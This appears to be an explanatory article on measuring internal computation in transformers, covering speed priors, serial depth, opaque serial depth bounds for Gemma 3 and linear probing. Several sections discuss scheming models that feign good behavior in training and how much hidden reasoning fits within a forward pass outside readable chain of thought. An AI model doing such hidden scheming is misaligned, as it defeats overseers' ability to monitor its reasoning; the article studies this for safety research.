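# Measuring how much internal computation a behavior uses in a fixed-compute neural network

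## Fixed-compute networks and the question a speed prior raises

A fixed-compute network is a neural network that performs the same operations on every input. Most large language models are close to this. At a given position in a text, they do as much arithmetic to finish a nursery rhyme as to produce the first digit of a long multiplication. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have tried to estimate how much of that constant computation a particular behavior uses. Some want to know whether large models waste their layers. Others are interested in a theory that pressure during training to use less computation changes the goals a model ends up with. Both groups need a way to tell which behaviors use more computation, even though the network's total computation stays the same.

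### The forward pass of a transformer

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the computation in a few equations. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Call it $h_0$. Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at every position. The first, $a_l$, comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions: the vector at the word "it" can pick up something from the vector at "kettle" a few words earlier. The second,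 $m_l$, comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Over the whole layer,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l .$$

The MLP takes $h_l + a_l$ as its input, so it can use what attention added in the same layer. After the last layer, a matrix called the output map turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

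The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to $h$ instead of replacing it, information from an early layer stays available until a later addition cancels it. The additive form also makes the network easy to experiment on. A researcher can apply the output map to $h$ halfway through the layers, or leave out one layer's $a_l + m_l$ and run the remaining layers as usual.

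### Why an easy token costs as much as a hard one

Multiplying a vector by an $m \times n$ matrix of weights takes about $2mn$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to whole networks, counting two operations per parameter for every token. Attention also requires operations that involve no weights, because it compares each position with the others and combines information from them. For a text of $T$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, this adds about $4Td$ operations per token in each layer.

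*DiffuMamba* (2025) gives dimensions for a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, which are enough for a rough count of its operations per token. Its vectors hold 1,920 numbers, and its MLP is four times as wide. In a standard layer of that size, attention uses four square matrices and the MLP uses two rectangular ones. Together they have about 44 million weights, which take about 88 million operations per token. With 1,000 tokens of text, the comparisons between positions add nearly 8 million. If the network has 24 such layers, and the embedding, final normalization and output map take the 193 million operations that *DiffuMamba* counts for them, the total is about 2.5 billion operations per token.

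For this network, the sum above depends only on the length of the text, not on which tokens it contains. If one text of exactly 1,000 tokens breaks off after "Monday, Tuesday," and another after "the fortieth prime number is", predicting the next token takes 2.5 billion operations in both cases. A part of the network whose output is zero doesn't reduce the count, since an ordinary implementation multiplies by zero as it does by any other number. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) describe standard transformers as spreading their operations uniformly across a sequence, and then train networks that spread them unevenly.

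### What a speed prior is

A speed prior is a preference, among solutions that perform equally well, for those that use less computation when run. The idea comes from the mathematical theory of prediction, in which an observer sees a string of symbols $x$ and tries to predict what comes next. Many computer programs could have printed $x$ but would continue it differently, so the observer has to decide how much weight to give each program. A prior is a rule for assigning these weights.

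Ray Solomonoff's 1964 rule weights programs by length alone. A program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-|p|}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. A program that takes a billion years to run gets the same weight as an instantaneous one of the same length.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a cost that includes time:

$$\text{cost}(p,x) = |p| + \log_2 t(p,x),$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs the same as one more bit of program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this cost into a prior in the most direct way, by giving each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its cost. The probability of a string is then the sum over all programs that print it:

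$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)} .$$

The name comes from Schmidhuber (2002), whose *The Speed Prior* built the original version from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so short programs get more time, and each phase counts half as much as the one before. Filan and colleagues prove that this amounts, up to a constant factor, to summing $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, so the original weighs program length twice as heavily as their variant does. In both versions, the total probability of all strings that no program can print within $t$ steps shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$, which is the property that motivated the idea.

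Two hypothetical programs that print the same string show how much the choice matters. Program A is 100 bits long and runs for about a million steps ($2^{20}$). Program B is 110 bits long and runs for 32 steps ($2^5$).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff (length only) | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-110}$ | A ahead by a factor of 1,024 |
| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-120}$ | $2^{-115}$ | B ahead by a factor of 32 |
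| Schmidhuber, up to a constant | $2^{-220}$ | $2^{-225}$ | A ahead by a factor of 32 |

So a prior that penalizes running time can still favor the slow program, because it also penalizes length. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger makes a related point in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), where he treats "the speed prior" as a family of priors. These may count a program's steps or measure a circuit's size or depth, and they may use the worst case or the average over inputs. They also differ in how much weight they give to speed relative to shortness.

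Hubinger also gives an example where favoring speed and favoring shortness select different programs. Balls bounce around in a box, and during training most of them meet only their near neighbors. The shortest program for predicting their motion has one general rule for any two balls. A faster program checks only neighboring pairs, which works until the balls start to mix. He argues that a strong enough penalty on time would select a lookup table that stores every answer. A commenter objected that this depends on the machine, because in a circuit, finding the right entry in a large table takes several steps in a row, and a very simple function needs fewer. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are not that simple.

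### What could extra thinking be charged against?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, care about speed priors because of a failure in which a model learns to pursue a different goal and behaves well in training only because doing so serves that goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that such a model has extra reasoning to do. It has to work out that performing well in training is to its advantage, and keep checking whether the time has come to act differently. A model with the intended goal can skip both steps. If training favors using less computation, it might therefore favor the intended goal, though nearly every step of this argument is open to dispute.

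The first difficulty is that training a transformer means searching over settings of its weights, and every setting takes the same time to run on a given input. The term $\log_2 t$ in Levin's formula is therefore the same for all the candidates and drops out of any comparison between them. A network that uses part of its forward pass for a hidden plan takes just as long as one that does not. Another commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected to using network size as a stand-in for slowness, because networks of the same depth have approximately the same speed.

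Carlsmith gives a rough calculation of how deciding to play along with training might still take computation away from the task, even though it doesn't lengthen the forward pass. He imagines a network of 1,000 layers that can carry out somewhat under 10,000 steps in a row for each input. If the decision takes at least ten of those steps, and useful work on the task starts only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task.

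Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and it depends on two important assumptions. The first is that the task could have used those ten steps. If a network has layers to spare on most inputs, the hidden reasoning takes essentially no computation away from the task. The second is that the reasoning and the task must happen one after the other. Carlsmith notes that a model might do some of the reasoning in parallel with the task, in which case his figure may not apply.

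### Serial depth and width

If a treasure hunt has twelve clues and each gives the hiding place of the next, twelve people finish it no sooner than one, because nobody can look for the fifth clue until someone has found the fourth. But twelve people can search twelve rooms for a lost key in the time it takes to search one room, because they can take a room each. Both jobs involve twelve searches, but they differ in serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. The treasure hunt has a serial depth of twelve. The key search has a serial depth of one and a width of twelve, where width is the amount of work done side by side at the same step.

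Counting a network's layers gives only a rough measure of its serial depth, since each layer contains many steps in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a stricter measure from complexity theory. They break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as one addition or one multiplication, and count the operations along the longest path from input to output. By this measure, adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together, while adding a thousand numbers takes ten steps.

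The depth of a network is then the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and is not absurdly large. The size limit is needed because extra width can replace depth. A table of all possible answers computes any function in few steps, but its size grows exponentially with the size of the input. Finding the smallest depth is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, each at the longest text the model accepts.

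At two operations per parameter, the 1-billion-parameter model performs at least 2 billion operations for each token. It does so in a sequence of no more than 4,490 steps, so it performs an average of more than 400,000 operations in parallel at each step. A forward pass is therefore very wide but comparatively shallow. The limit on depth applies only within a single pass. A model can get around it by writing out a chain of thought, text it produces for itself before answering, because each new token starts another forward pass that can build on the tokens before it.

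Hidden reasoning that must finish before the model can answer uses serial depth, which is scarce. If the reasoning can instead run alongside the task and join it near the end, it uses only width, and a network with hundreds of thousands of simultaneous operations may have plenty. The total number of operations is the same in both cases, so a measurement has to use information from inside the forward pass. The candidate measures are the layer at which an outside classifier can first read a piece of information, the layer at which the model's own prediction settles, the layers a behavior doesn't need, the length of the causal paths behind an output, the number of active parts, the spread of the work over token positions, and the depth a network uses when its design allows it to stop early.

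## Computation available, computation used and computation needed

Suppose a network has to find the largest of eight numbers, and its layers have room for twenty comparisons in a row. It might work through the list, comparing each number with the largest so far, which takes seven comparisons one after another. Or it might run a knockout tournament, with four comparisons side by side, then two, then one, which also takes seven comparisons but only three rounds. No method that compares two numbers at a time can finish in fewer than three rounds, because after two rounds a result can depend on at most four of the eight numbers.

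Available computation is what the architecture permits. Used computation is what the trained network does on a given input to produce its behavior. Needed computation is the least any network would require to compute the same function. For the network that works through the list, the depth available is twenty, the depth used is seven and the depth needed is three. Arguments about speed priors depend mostly on the computation used, which is the hardest of the three to determine.

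### The depth an architecture permits

Opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the Gemma 3 models, measures available depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do in sequence without passing through anything a person could read. Each step is one gate of a circuit. A gate either combines two numbers or applies a function to one number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

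The worked example is an MLP that takes one number as input and outputs one number. It has two hidden layers of four neurons each, and each neuron computes one number.

- In the first hidden layer, every neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. The four neurons work at the same time, so the layer takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
- In the second, every neuron multiplies the four incoming numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step), for a total of 4.
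- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons would add one step to each sum and bring the depth to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would bring it to 13.

For a network with $S$ parameters that computes a function $f_\theta$, the formal definition is

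$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and whose size is at most polynomial in $S$, and $P$ ranges over the paths through $C$.

The size limit, which rules out lookup tables, matters most for models that run many passes before they write anything. Gemma 3 chooses among 262,144 tokens, or $2^{18}$, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 18,000 bits, and looking up its answer in a table takes about 18,000 steps. A single forward pass already takes fewer steps than that, so a table wouldn't shorten it. But suppose a model fed its final vector back into its first layer for 1,000 passes before writing anything. If each pass were as deep as one in the smallest Gemma 3 model, the computation would take more than four million steps, and a table would reduce this to about 18,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that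 being able to store all the answers in a table doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning.

Their bounds for the Gemma 3 family look different when compared with the number of layers. The last column gives the results of their program for automating the calculation.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Steps per layer | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 | 5,728 |
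| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 | 14,856 |

Most layers of the 1-billion-parameter model let a token attend only to the 512 most recent tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. Attention takes 71 steps, the MLP takes 28, and four normalizations, which rescale the vector to keep its numbers in a manageable range, take 68. The remaining two add results to the residual stream. Few people would call rescaling reasoning, but it accounts for about 40% of such a layer's depth.

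*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) bounds the same model at 1,954 steps. Its gates may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several operations can merge into one gate. The nine-step MLP above, for example, has a depth of one, because a single gate can compute any function of one number. The paper also lets most of the rescaling run in parallel with other work.

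A claim that some behavior takes a hundred steps is therefore meaningless without a definition of a step. Layers are a reasonable unit for comparing standard transformers with one another. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for their version of the depth,

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17),$$

for $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, it gives 82 steps per layer. Doubling the length of the vectors adds four steps to each layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

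### Which points count as readable

Both versions measure depth between points that a person could read, which the papers call interpretable nodes. The calculation starts at each point and follows every path back until it reaches another readable point. If the words in a chain of thought count as readable, every path ends after one forward pass, and a model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning has the same opaque depth as one that answers immediately. If the words don't count as readable, the paths run through all the passes and the depth is about a thousand times greater.

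Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice to the user. They suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, or considering what training optimized the node to do. Sheffield and colleagues instead set fixed rules for "natural-language-rooted nodes". Pre-training must first have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at the node, which can include code and images as well as text. The node's possible outputs must still be tokens that got their meanings in this way, which rules out invented tokens and raw vectors. The developers must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data, such as an encoding of another model's activations. Sheffield and colleagues also exclude nodes through which training passes gradients, the quantities that determine how to adjust each weight, though they think the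 other rules already imply this.

Anyone who knows the architecture, the training plan and how the model will run can apply these rules before training starts. But a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because they want to detect changes of architecture. Feeding vectors back for 1,000 passes multiplies the depth by 1,000. Running the layers several times per token, as reports suggest OpenAI's Astra may do, multiplies the depth by the number of runs.

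Sheffield and colleagues found a case where available depth is a poor guide to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 61 layers, performs two long normalization procedures in each layer. Each procedure adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200 across the network, which is more than six times their bound for all of Gemma 3 1B. Yet each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high depth a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it.

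### The least that any network would need

The formula for $\text{Depth}(f_\theta)$ defines a needed depth, since it takes the minimum over every circuit that computes the trained function. The published bounds, however, come from the network's architecture, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program doesn't require trained weights. With every weight in Gemma 3 1B set to zero, the bound would stay at 4,490, although the model would ignore its input and a circuit could produce its constant output in no steps.

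The computation needed depends on the function being computed, so it is the same for any two networks that compute that function, even if one goes through a list item by item and the other compares the items in pairs, as in a tournament. It also depends on which inputs the function covers. For a single prompt, the minimum is zero, because a circuit can output the correct answer as a constant. How much computation a behavior needs is therefore a meaningful question only for a set of prompts with different answers.

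If network size is unlimited, the depth a function needs can be almost useless as a measure of how hard the function is. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that every ReLU network, however deep, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. Hertrich had earlier helped formulate a contrary conjecture, that finding the largest of $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers, the number of rounds in a knockout tournament with $n$ players. A two-layer network for five numbers disproved it, and computer searches then extended the construction to twelve. The new theorem covers every $n$, and its two-layer bound can't be improved, because one hidden layer can't find the largest of three numbers. The theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, whose attention layers also multiply activations together.

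These shallow networks can be very wide. A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers as $\max(s,t) = t + \text{ReLU}(s-t)$, which takes one neuron for the difference and two more to carry $t$ forward. Finding the maximum of six numbers through rounds of these pairwise comparisons takes three hidden layers and 17 neurons in total. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network for the same task with two hidden layers, which have 17 neurons in the first and 41 in the second.

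*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a two-layer construction for any number of inputs. For ten numbers, its formula gives 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, whereas a tournament uses 31 neurons in four layers. Much smaller two-layer networks may exist, since the same formula gives 315,872 second-layer neurons for six numbers, while Myrisiotis's construction needs only 41. The saving in depth also depends on how depth is measured. If each gate takes two inputs, adding 1.25 trillion numbers takes 41 steps, while the tournament takes four.

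A size limit makes the question meaningful again, but finding the minimum is then a hard computational problem. In *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Lee (2026) proves this for the number of neurons such a network needs to approximate a target function to a given accuracy. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. It converts each formula into a target function with $d$ inputs. Approximating that function takes no hidden neurons if the formula can't be made true, and at least $d+2$ if it can. An efficient way to find the minimum would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This is a worst-case result, so the minimum may still be easy to find for particular functions.

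Circuits made of logic gates present a similar obstacle. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, from the complete table of a function's outputs, whether a circuit of at most $k$ gates can compute the function. *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* (Murray and Williams, 2017) notes that an efficient algorithm for this problem would imply that pseudorandom functions do not exist. Much of cryptography relies on these functions, which can be computed quickly but which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. Researchers studying a language model never have the complete table, only the model's outputs on some prompts. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman) discusses a 2020 result that the corresponding problem for a partly specified function is hard, under a standard assumption about how long 3-SAT takes to solve.

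Theory can still show that some tasks need depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size can solve this problem in general if its depth grows only logarithmically with input size. This suggests that a single forward pass has limited room for planning. But the result describes how depth must grow with problem size, and doesn't give the number of layers a particular plan needs.

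### Tests for a measure of computation used

A network's architecture determines the maximum computation it can use, and the function it computes requires some minimum, which is usually unknown. Finding how much a trained network uses within this range requires measuring the network itself. Proposed methods differ in what they count, but a good one should meet the following conditions.

A measure of computation used should be causal, meaning that it counts only computation that contributes to the behavior. A network that finds the largest of eight numbers might also add them up, and a researcher could read the total from its activations. If changing the total in the activations never changes the answer, the addition should not be counted. Deleting parts one at a time is an imperfect check, because a network might find the largest number twice and rely on the second copy only when the first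 is missing. Deleting either copy alone would then have no effect on the answer.

A measure of computation used should also give the same result when someone rewrites the network without changing what it does. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output of the network the same, but makes the neuron's activation ten times larger. A measure that adds up the sizes of activations would increase. Similarly, replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, would increase a count of active neurons.

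Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite as an advantage of circuit depth that it depends only on the function, not on how the function is implemented. A measure of used computation has to depend partly on the implementation. If it gave the same result for every network that computes a function, it would give the tournament and the search through the list the same value, and would be a measure of needed computation. It should therefore be unaffected by changes of scale and labeling but sensitive to changes of algorithm. Some changes fall in between, such as merging two steps into one, so the measure needs a stated rule about what counts as a step.

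The purpose of such a measure is to compare behaviors, so its results should mean the same thing for each one. Suppose it records the layer at which some classifier first reaches 60% accuracy. That accuracy is barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, but it shows considerable knowledge when the task is to name a country's capital. The same threshold would make the yes-or-no question seem to use less computation even if the network did equal work on both. Speed-prior arguments require a harder comparison, between two models that give the same answers in training but have different learned goals, so the measure has to detect a difference in computation when the outputs are identical.

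Finally, the measure should separate depth from width. The search through the list and the tournament both take seven comparisons, so a count of operations can't distinguish them, even though the search has a depth of seven and the tournament a depth of three. Carlsmith's estimate of the extra computation needed for scheming assumed that the extra reasoning delays the task. A high count of active parts would not confirm this, since those parts might all have run in parallel with the task. Depth alone can also mislead, as the long normalizations in DeepSeek-V4-Pro show, so the measure should include both the number of sequential steps and the amount of work done at each step.

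## The layer at which a concept can first be read by a linear probe

A language model that answers "Argentina" to "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" has to arrive at the country somewhere in its forward pass. Researchers look for the place by training a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and picks the label with the highest score. Training changes the probe but not the network. The first decodable layer is the earliest layer at which the probe's accuracy on held-out cases exceeds a stated threshold. This layer's number may not be the depth the network used to work the information out.

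### What the definition has to specify

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition precise enough to reuse. Its small transformers are given the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then output the node a given number of hops from a starting node. A four-hop question passes through three intermediate nodes, so every step has a known correct label, although training never rewards the model for predicting the intermediate nodes.

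For each layer $\ell$ and hop $h$, they train a probe to name the node reached after that hop, using the residual stream just before the answer. The training set has 4,000 prompts with five questions each. The test set has 1,000 other prompts, so no cycle appears in both. A control probe gets the same vectors with shuffled labels. The first decodable layer for the hop is the smallest $\ell$ for which

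$$\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}(\ell,h)-\text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}(\ell,h)\ge 0.5 .$$

Guessing succeeds one time in 16, so the real probe has to be right in at least about 56% of the held-out cases.

Defensible thresholds for calling a concept readable can give results several layers apart. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) played recorded speech to Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that takes in raw sound. One of their probes detected voicing, which is whether the speaker's vocal cords are vibrating. Its score peaked at layer 7 but was within one standard error of the peak by layer 5 and within 5% of it by layer 2.

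### From thermometers to effective depth

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes of this kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. The information about what is in the picture can't have grown along the way, because each layer computes its output only from what earlier layers pass on. The first layer where a probe can read a concept therefore marks a change in the format of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as rows of hexadecimal digits, which holds all the information in the picture but doesn't help a person recognize the danger.

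Some of the drop in probe error across layers can occur without training. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut this error from 8% to 2%.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied probes to BERT, a language model from Google. Because a model may spread information over several layers or discard it later, they gave each probe access to layer $\ell$ and all the layers below it. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, their "expected layer" is

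$$\bar{E}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}} .$$

For example, if layer 2 adds six points and layer 10 adds two, the expected layer is $(12+20)/8=4$. In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. On many tasks, though, most of the improvement came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to easy examples that the model can solve with shallow statistics. The expected layer therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard examples in the test set as well as on the task, so this order is not purely a ranking of tasks by difficulty.

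A related measure, effective depth, is more directly connected to speed priors. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines it as the first layer at which assigning each training example to the nearest class center gives an error of at most $\epsilon$. A class's center is the average of its examples' vectors at that layer. This rule is a kind of linear classifier, because the boundary between two centers is flat.

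In every image classifier with at least eight hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rule correctly classified almost all training images from the eighth layer up. Adding layers hardly changed a network's effective depth, but making the labels harder to learn increased it. On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 1%, a ten-layer network had an effective depth of 5, which rose to 10 when 2% of the labels were random.

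Galanti and colleagues conclude that ordinary training favors solutions of low effective depth. This resembles a speed prior on depth, though it arises without any penalty on computation. They also point out that effective depth is a property of the network rather than of the function it computes, as a measure of computation used should be. But the rule shows only that the classes are separable at layer 8, not what later layers do or whether the network's answers depend on them.

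### A jump in the middle of the network

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, applied the nearest-center rule to language models answering questions about 2,256 facts. The facts have only 62 different answers, all of them countries, cities, languages or sports, so many unrelated questions share an answer. At each layer, Rana computed a center for each answer by averaging the residual stream at the last prompt position over all training questions to which the model gave that answer. Readability is the share of test questions whose vector lies nearest the center for the answer the model actually gave. The test questions concern different people, towns, films and companies from the training questions.

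In all four models, readability jumped within a single layer. Rana calls this the onset layer and defines it as the first layer at which readability reaches the midpoint between chance and its peak.

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Depth of onset | Readability one layer earlier | At onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
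| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

With shuffled answers, readability was only 6% to 8%. A classifier given only the spelling of the question reached 11% to 18%, since some names suggest a country. Removing the directions that the models use to write the 62 answer names did not change the high readability late in the network, so the centers represent more than the output words.

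The jump is sharp, but it may not show when the model found the answer. Rana measured only the last position, while the name "Aníbal Ponce" appears several tokens earlier. The model could work out "Argentina" at the position of the name and then copy it to the last position in one attention step. Rana suggests, but did not test, that the answer reaches the last position only at the onset layer. If so, the model computed the answer in earlier layers and at other positions.

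### The order of steps in two-hop questions

Questions with an intermediate step can test whether concepts become readable in the order the model computes them. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, a model would seem to need to identify the country first. Researchers call this intermediate item the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, the bridge is strongly present by layer 5, where the second hop, from the bridge to the answer, begins. The study used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's output map to an intermediate layer.

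The pattern does not hold for longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four hops, keeping only those where the model answered both the whole question and every step correctly. They copied a vector from the model into a placeholder in a second prompt and checked which entities the model then wrote about. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

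| Question | First bridge, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

If these figures measured the computation each answer needs, a four-hop answer would take less than half the depth of a two-hop answer. Vectors from early layers can produce noisy text that mentions an entity by accident, but the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained after two kinds of filtering. Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts at several positions at once, and that some of these point to the answer before the model has retrieved the steps in between. Later attention layers then select among them. An early reading of the answer may therefore be closer to a good guess than to a finished chain of reasoning.

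### From "readable at layer k" to "cost k layers"

If a linear probe reads a concept at layer $k$ with a given accuracy on held-out cases, then the first $k$ layers and one matrix are enough to compute it with that accuracy on similar cases. So $k$ is an upper bound on the depth needed. It doesn't measure the depth used, because the network may have done nothing relevant in most of those layers, or may have done the work in a form that the probe can't read.

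Sesodia and colleagues compared a model that has 32 separate layers with one that runs a block of four layers eight times, so both have the same depth. On four-hop questions, the looped model's intermediate nodes became readable a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the ordinary model, which needed a lower learning rate to learn the task, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30. The probes can't show whether the first 25 layers were idle or did preparatory computation. In another looped model, with a two-layer block, hops 2 to 7 of an eight-hop question never became readable, yet the model reached the right node.

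A more flexible probe might have found them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. But the more computation a probe can do, the less its success shows about the network.

### When the probe does the work

A probe with a hidden layer, attached at layer $k$, is roughly as powerful as a linear probe at layer $k+1$, and it can also memorize labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for memorization by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them, so a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on this control.

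One test used ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Because the hidden-layer probe could learn even random labels well, its high accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

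The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its margin over the control was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels are an odd standard of comparison. The control task always gives "love" the same label, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, so the best model for the task just memorizes each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. The count includes the bits that describe the probe, so a complicated probe lowers the total only if it saves more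 bits on the labels than its description adds.

Another approach is to treat the form of the probe as part of what one measures. Usable information, a quantity that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend to several inputs, is the number of bits by which a vector $R$ improves predictions of a label $Y$ when the predictor must come from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$:

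$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R).$$

The first $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the average error, in bits, of the best predictor in the family without $R$, and the second is the same quantity with $R$. An encrypted document has as much ordinary information about its topic as the original, but almost none that a linear probe can use. Decrypting it creates usable information through computation, so usable information is much closer to what a measure of computation should record.

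Hewitt and colleagues measure how much information a layer provides beyond the word embedding. They train one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding together with the layer's vector, and take the difference in performance. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, ordinary probing showed information about parts of speech fading in the later layers. Their method showed that the part already present in the embeddings faded, while the part that depended on context lasted much longer.

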